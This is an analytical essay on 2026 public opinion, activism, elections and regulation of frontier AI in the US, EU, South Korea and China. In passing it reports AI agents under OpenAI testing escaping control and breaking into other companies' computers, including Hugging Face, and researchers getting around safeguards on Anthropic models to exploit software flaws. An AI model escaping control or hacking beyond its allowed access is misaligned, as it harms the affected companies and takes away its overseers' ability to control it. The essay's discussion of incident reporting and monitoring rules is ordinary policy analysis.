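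AI fits the first two conditions fairly well at present, because most people use it and few have lost a job to it. It doesn't fit the third, because new models and accidents keep appearing. Downs also observed that laws and agencies created while public attention is high often outlast that attention. A short burst of public anger could therefore have a lasting effect, but only if legislators acted before it faded.

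Patriotism has not weakened opposition on a large scale, though it could. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll chose careful development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In the September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority, well below the share who wanted AI kept under human control. The argument about competing with China may be having more effect on Republicans, whose confidence in AI has grown under a president who constantly talks about winning.

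The next round of surveys could help decide between these forecasts. The thresholds below are judgements, set at least 5 points from the latest figure so that sampling error alone would seldom cross them:

| Measure | Latest figure | Would favour growth in 2027 | Would favour decline in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew Research Center) | 52% | 57% or more | 47% or less |
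| The same, Republicans only | 49% | 55% or more | 43% or less |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 39% | 45% or more | 33% or less |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own jobs obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 38% or more | 22% or less |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% | 37% or more | 23% or less |

If Democrats became more worried and Republicans less, the national average might not move. Opposition would then be stronger in one party but less useful for passing a law, because most bills need votes from both parties to get through the Senate.

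The share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem can hardly fall from 1 percent, so only a rise would be informative. If the share stayed at 5 percent for several months, members of Congress would have reason to think that some of their own seats depended on the issue.

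## What protest, lobbying and elections have changed

American activists have stopped or delayed dozens of data centres, but no campaign is known to have stopped a company from training a frontier model. A town council can refuse permission for a building, whereas a company in the United States needs nobody's permission to train a model. This explains more of the difference than the campaigns' skill or popularity. Activists who want to limit the models themselves have to persuade either Congress or the companies, and so far they have gained sympathy but little legislation.

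### Protests outside the AI companies

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, holds legal demonstrations and wants a treaty to pause development of the most powerful models. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban and is willing to break the law to draw attention to it. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 one of its activists, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic for about a month. OpenAI and Anthropic both carried on as before after these protests.

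PauseAI has had more success with a narrower complaint, which politicians can support without taking a view on superintelligence. In June 2025 its members demonstrated outside Google DeepMind in London, accusing the company of releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British politicians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised.

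Some of the best evidence that demonstrations can change policy comes from studies of rainfall. Rain keeps people at home without changing their politics, so economists can compare places where it rained on the day of a protest with similar places where it didn't. Andreas Madestam and colleagues did this in 2013 for the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, more people came, Republicans won more votes in the 2010 midterms, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively. Those rallies took place in hundreds of towns and left behind local groups that kept working until the election. AI protests have been much smaller, and a crowd outside an office in San Francisco or London threatens very few legislators' seats.

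### Violence, and whether radicals help moderates

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an apparent threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had warned the police and the AI companies about him. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. He had posted in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI condemned the attack. The same month someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt in either April attack.

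Leaders who condemn violence also have a practical reason to do so. The political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties near the Black-led protests of the 1960s with similar counties further away. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by about 2 percent. Violent protests turned news coverage and public concern towards law and order, and Wasow estimates that in 1968 they moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters to the Republicans.

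Experiments on what sociologists call the radical flank seem to show the opposite. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people supported a moderate group more after reading about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, even violent ones, produced this effect, but a radical agenda alone did not. A later study of the British climate movement found a similar effect outside the laboratory. After Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway, people who had heard about the protest became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

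These results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. The experiments told people which group had done what and immediately asked for their opinion. Wasow measured votes, cast by people who may not have distinguished between the groups and who also cared about order. Stop AI's blockades could therefore make PauseAI look moderate, but only to people who have heard of both, and a petrol bomb would probably damage both groups. The research doesn't suggest that Yudkowsky and Soares make Amodei's proposals more popular just by asking for more.

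### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI work on legislators directly. ControlAI's British bill won support in Parliament but not from the government.

On 15 September 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written a much milder safety bill, told the meeting that the bill should "just be the start". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no AI safety bill had enough support to advance at the time, that the second-ranking Republican in the Senate did not expect one to get a vote, and that Republican senators hardly discussed the subject at their policy lunch. Trump had called the issue a "hoax".

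The lobbyists have gained supporters in both parties and bills that are ready to use. These gains may matter later. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that laws tend to pass when a crisis or an election briefly makes legislators willing to act, and that legislators then turn to proposals already written. But speakers at the assembly wanted different laws. Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, while Trahan's bill would make developers publish safety plans and would override state laws on AI development for three years, which some safety advocates oppose. A coalition this broad can easily get attention but may split over the first bill that has a chance of passing.

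### Unions, professions and employees

Workers have won binding limits on AI in industries that could not run without their labor. Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract after a 148-day strike in 2023 that bars studios from making writers use AI or treating a machine's output as a writer's work. Actors won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. Professions can also seek limits through legislatures. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with the support of the state's social workers. All of these limits apply to particular uses of AI and don't affect how capable the next model will be.

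Employees of AI companies are closer to the models, but they depend on management to grant concessions and keep them in place. In 2018, thousands of Google workers objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped that promise in 2025.

Jacob Coxon tried to apply pressure by resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered the more careful of the two. When he resigned, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and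 gave up his shares in order to leave. Giving up the shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

Four days later Dario Amodei called in an essay for AI development to slow down. The order of events suggests that Coxon was not the reason, since Amodei was moving towards that position before Coxon resigned. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had already called in early June for slowing or suspending development. In late July Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and Amodei signed the employees' letter. Amodei himself cited the attack by OpenAI's agents and the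 faster pace of research. Coxon may still have affected when the essay appeared and how many people read it.

### Campaigns against data centres

The most widely quoted counts of local opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled, to 833 in 49 states according to *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026).

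That headline leaves out the word "delayed". The "blocked or delayed" total includes both projects that a council has rejected for good and projects that will open a few months late. The dollar figure is the announced value of each whole project, most of which the developer may still spend. The public summary gives no rule for deciding whether a delay was caused by opponents or by a shortage of money or electricity, and Data Center Watch sells its project-level data. The totals are best read as a measure of how many projects have run into organised opposition.

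The summary called the first quarter "a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike". In the second quarter, the count fell 40 percent to 45 projects, and their value fell by about half to $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Some of the first-quarter surge may have been seasonal, because most state legislatures do much of their work early in the year. But the campaigns had not faded by the third quarter, when an estimated $64 billion of planned investment was halted, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). If that figure covers only cancellations, it is a larger setback than a similar sum that included delays.

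State governments have moved more slowly than towns. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. Local councils and voters have imposed many more restrictions, usually zoning rules or temporary halts. Some of the campaigns began before critics in Washington took up the AI boom. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting over pollution and utility costs for years.

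### Why a building is easier to stop than a model

Data centres are easier to oppose than new AI models. A data centre needs land, planning consent, water and a grid connection, and each application gives opponents a date and a public meeting. The people who would live with the noise and higher bills are neighbours, so they can organise easily and vote out the councillors who decide. Developers can often build elsewhere, so they have less to lose by giving in. A new model's possible harms fall on everyone rather than on one community, and the company developing it can train it in data centres that are already running.

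Opponents of a data centre also don't have to agree about AI, so someone who uses a chatbot every day can sign a petition against one. When University of Massachusetts researchers asked Americans to explain their opposition in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 15 percent their quality of life, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). This range of motives also limits what the movement can be used for, because a developer who paid for the power lines and made the fans quieter would satisfy many of the opponents.

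If chips are scarce and sites are plentiful, these campaigns only move AI, because a company that loses one site puts the same chips in another. The campaigns slow AI if sites with enough electricity are scarce, because some chips will have no site to run in. The Texas election may show which is true. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium on construction until the legislature acts, in a session that ends in mid-2027. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Texas accounts for 41 percent of the new American capacity due in 2028. When other states where policy may tighten are included, nearly two-thirds of that year's capacity could face delays. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction.

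If the whole two-thirds were delayed by six months, and sites would otherwise have opened evenly through the year, a third of 2028's new capacity would arrive in 2029 instead. That would be a real setback for the companies, but they could protect their research by renting less computing power to customers. On Epoch AI's best estimate, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold in the same six months. Local opposition can therefore noticeably slow the growth of AI services, but it would probably slow frontier research much less. It could also make a future treaty harder to enforce if it pushed companies from a few enormous sites, which satellites can see, to many small ones or to countries that don't admit inspectors.

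### The money in the November elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

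They spent most of it before the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts $50.7 million in the primaries, more than two-fifths of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law. By late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. These are the clearest tests:

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
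|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
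| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Neither side's money appears to have had much effect here. In New York the safety network outspent its rival by nearly two to one and lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a mandate for light regulation. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews used the industry's spending as an argument in her campaign against "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans either network supported lost. Altman had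 already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC's win rate doesn't measure its influence, because it can raise that rate by giving to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. It may still have earned some gratitude from members who would have won anyway, and it has just over $20 million left.

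Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements attacking data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). This was well over the total for both AI networks.

### What the Democratic gains prove

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the election result "an AI earthquake". Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. That count means little without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, about 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters by chance.

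The president's party has also lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002. Voters in 2026 were angry about prices and corruption, and Ruddock (2026) concedes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that statewide races are rarely decided by one issue. Smith (2026) adds in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The Massachusetts researchers say only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed", and the evidence supports little more than that. A better test would compare the swing in precincts near a planned data centre with the swing in similar precincts elsewhere. Aronoff (2026) examines a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd District in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, but the result in one district cannot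 show whether data centres or other issues moved voters that year.

Politicians may act on the "earthquake" whether or not it happened. Curi reports that Democratic groups ran advertisements against Republicans over a 2025 vote to weaken state AI laws, and that Democrats unseated Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after campaigning on AI policy. Those results could alarm a Republican in a marginal seat even without proof that AI policy decided the races.

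The ballot measures are clearer evidence because people voted only on data centres. Voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to outright bans in Ohio, and one in Kansas was actually about battery storage. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. The 41 places were not a random sample, though, because someone in each had cared enough to get a question onto the ballot, and towns that welcome data centres had no reason to hold a vote.

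### One campaign, from petition to law

Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan volunteer movement, is the clearest example of a campaign that led to law. It supported charter amendments to restrict very large data centres in ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed. Jessica Baker, a co-founder, told Ruddock that measures in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville, Trenton and other places had won more than 70 percent of the vote.

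The movement probably did not decide the ten votes, even though it won them all. Almost every such measure in the country passed, including those Conserve Ohio had nothing to do with. An amendment with 70 percent support would still have passed without two in every seven of its supporters.

The movement may well be the reason the votes were held. In Ohio a charter amendment reaches the ballot through a two-thirds majority of the council or a petition from a tenth of the electors. Even if most residents dislike data centres, their disapproval has no effect until somebody writes the legal text or collects signatures. Some of the ten towns might have acted without the movement, since several had watched neighbouring communities deal with a project and wanted to act before they faced one themselves. To measure the movement's influence, a researcher would need to compare them with Ohio towns that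 faced similar proposals but had no organised group, and count how many of those held a vote.

Campaigners against superintelligence also have majority support for safety rules, but they have no equivalent of the charter petition because the United States has no federal referendum. They have to go through Congress, where the Speaker of the House can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote.

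## Which rules bind AI companies now, and are they tightening?

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. Its developers must follow rules from the European Union, a few American states and some Asian governments, as well as older laws on exports and consumer protection. Most of the new rules require a company to write down how it manages risks, disclose the result and report serious accidents, but none limits how capable a model may become.

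### Five sets of rules

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026) | Anyone supplying such a model in the EU, with extra duties for the largest, normally those above 10^25 FLOP | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
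| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State attorney general; a new state office supervises | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
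| South Korea's AI Basic Act (from January 2026) | Companies supplying AI in South Korea, with safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Telling users they are dealing with AI, labelling its output, managing risks throughout a large model's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China's rules on generative AI (from August 2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway opinion, lawful content, labels on AI output | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws, the highest being 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for misusing personal data |

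The fines differ greatly relative to a company's revenue. A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue for any large company. California's $1 million fine equals about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties, and 18 minutes' revenue for a company earning $30 billion a year. Even ten violations would cost the larger company only about three hours' revenue. California's law therefore relies mostly on companies' fear of a public lawsuit.

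### Europe's new powers

The European duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish companies for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, as Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Withdrawal from a market of 450 million people is probably a stronger threat than a fine. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

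The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to model providers. Providers of the largest models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. No fine appears to have followed yet.

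The EU has limited capacity to enforce its AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By March, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be their contact point for the rest of the Act.

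The EU has postponed much of those national authorities' work, which gives them more time to prepare. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delays the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the deadline is August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and those bans have been in force since 2 December, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

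### California's law and the accident it missed

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A framework must explain how the company tests for "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would be within the law.

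The law also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review.

California's SB 53 did not cover the attack in which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into other companies' computers, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater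 risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, thinks the attack shows that narrowing the law was a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law, but it is not known to have brought a case over the model.

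State officials have so far made more use of older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, citing state laws on subjects including consumer protection, data security and privacy (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta also has a binding agreement from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, whose terms include an internal committee to review each model's safety. A coalition of attorneys general from several states told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Their letter can't compel OpenAI to comply, but any of the attorneys general could sue.

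According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that, like California's, focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing.

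### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has the widest scope relative to its penalties. It covers ordinary AI products as well as frontier models, and requires large foreign suppliers to appoint a Korean representative. A company that neglects its safety duties faces a fine only if it then disobeys an order to correct the problem, and the government promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. The $20,000 fine is trivial for a large developer. The order matters more, because the ministry can tell a company to suspend a practice.

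China's rules are older and focus instead on services that could influence public opinion. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, such a service must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it reaches the public. In practice, regulators examine a chatbot's training data and its answers to politically sensitive questions. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says this registration process has become a licensing regime that gives the government a veto over AI products. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, regulators acted against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products.

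The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model far above any Western threshold and use it internally without registering it under these rules. China has the strictest control of the five over what a released model may output, but it does little to restrain a dangerous model that the developer keeps in-house.

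### What the White House accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a promise and not a law. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The companies agreed to four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

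- controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The controls must start during training, before any release, and the accord specifically mentions models that hack into systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did during testing. It goes further than SB 53 in these respects, but it contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

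In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it bought in February 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

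A company could meet every deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, publishing a plan and holding one meeting, though that would still be more than some companies do now. A public promise also has some legal force in the United States, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, which might include one that advertised audits it never had. But the administration would have to decide to bring the case, and the president has told the companies to police themselves.

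### How Washington reviews models before release

The federal government has three ways to examine a new model before the public gets it, and only one of them is compulsory.

The oldest rules come from agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The agreements give government researchers access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not require anyone to publish the researchers' results and did not cover every frontier company.

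Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409*, set up the broader voluntary scheme of up to 30 days' early access. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and its director decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Officials also help choose the "trusted partners", such as power grid operators, who receive covered models first. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the scheme.

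Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders can't tell whether any model has failed a test, or whether failing would have consequences.

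The order cites no statute that would let the government make the scheme compulsory. An analysis in Just Security argues that without such a statute, courts would quickly stop an attempt to turn the scheme into a licensing requirement.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law, which restricts sales of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. A US company had warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it switched off both models worldwide.

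On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request and received approval for a general launch on 8 July.

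Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the authority "plausible". One of its two grounds was a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a model that can write working attacks fits that description fairly well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists several problems:

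- In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have it.
- The letter's other ground covers foreign military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner on earth.
- The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology.

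A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The government has withdrawn the controls, so a court may never decide the question. The head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee in July that the decision had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026).

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is close to the Democrats, but OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later supports its account. The think tank also worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour friendly companies or political allies. One compulsory order and one request are too few to establish a system, and neither stopped a company from training models or using them internally. But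 they show that an administration opposed to regulation could, if alarmed enough, have a frontier model withdrawn worldwide without a new law.

### The fight over state laws

American states can regulate AI unless federal law overrides (preempts) their laws. The industry wants a single set of national rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband grants. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so its effect depends on judges and Congress. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

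In June 2026, Lori Trahan and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, published a draft of their bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning federal standards would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce those standards. The bill would end California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

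In exchange, the draft would apply safety duties nationwide. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, but raises the maximum penalty to $1 million a day. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it turns the current floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

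Suppose, for example, that a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an accident, as California does. If that were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour limit. A ceiling would give every company 15 days, and a state that noticed a new danger would have to wait for Congress to act or for the override to expire.

A Senate draft goes further, both in adding federal controls and in overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting, states that negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar want to legally require AI developers to design against catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests. Because the power to block releases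 would rest on a statute and come with a right of appeal, it would avoid most of the legal objections to the letter Anthropic received.

Some federal bills of late 2026 would instead leave stronger state laws in place, but none has passed. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said an AI law "would be impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democratic victory, although the new Congress might agree on a federal standard. Trump could veto such a standard, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

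### Is regulation growing?

The evidence that regulation will grow instead of a ban looks mixed. During 2026, duties on AI companies took effect in California and South Korea, Illinois passed a law on frontier AI, and the EU gained the power to fine model developers. But some rules have been postponed or repealed, and some promises are only voluntary.

The EU has tightened its rules for frontier models on schedule but delayed its rules for everyday AI by 12 to 16 months. Someone refused a job by an algorithm therefore has weaker protection than the original Act provided for. The frontier rules matter more for the question of superintelligence. The duties they impose date from 2024, and only their enforcement is new. So far, that enforcement consists of written questions from a small office.

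China has steadily added rules. It made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025 and raised the fines in its cybersecurity law from January 2026. These changes extend the state's control over products and content. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, which might have covered development too, but the 2025 plan did not.

Whether American rules are tightening depends on the level of government. In January 2025 Trump repealed President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. No binding federal duty has replaced it. The accord and the review scheme address some of the same issues, but companies can legally leave either. Formal federal regulation has therefore shrunk since 2024, even though officials intervened more forcefully in June 2026 than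 Biden's officials ever did. Such intervention can end as quickly as it began, and companies cannot plan for it because they are not allowed to read the rules.

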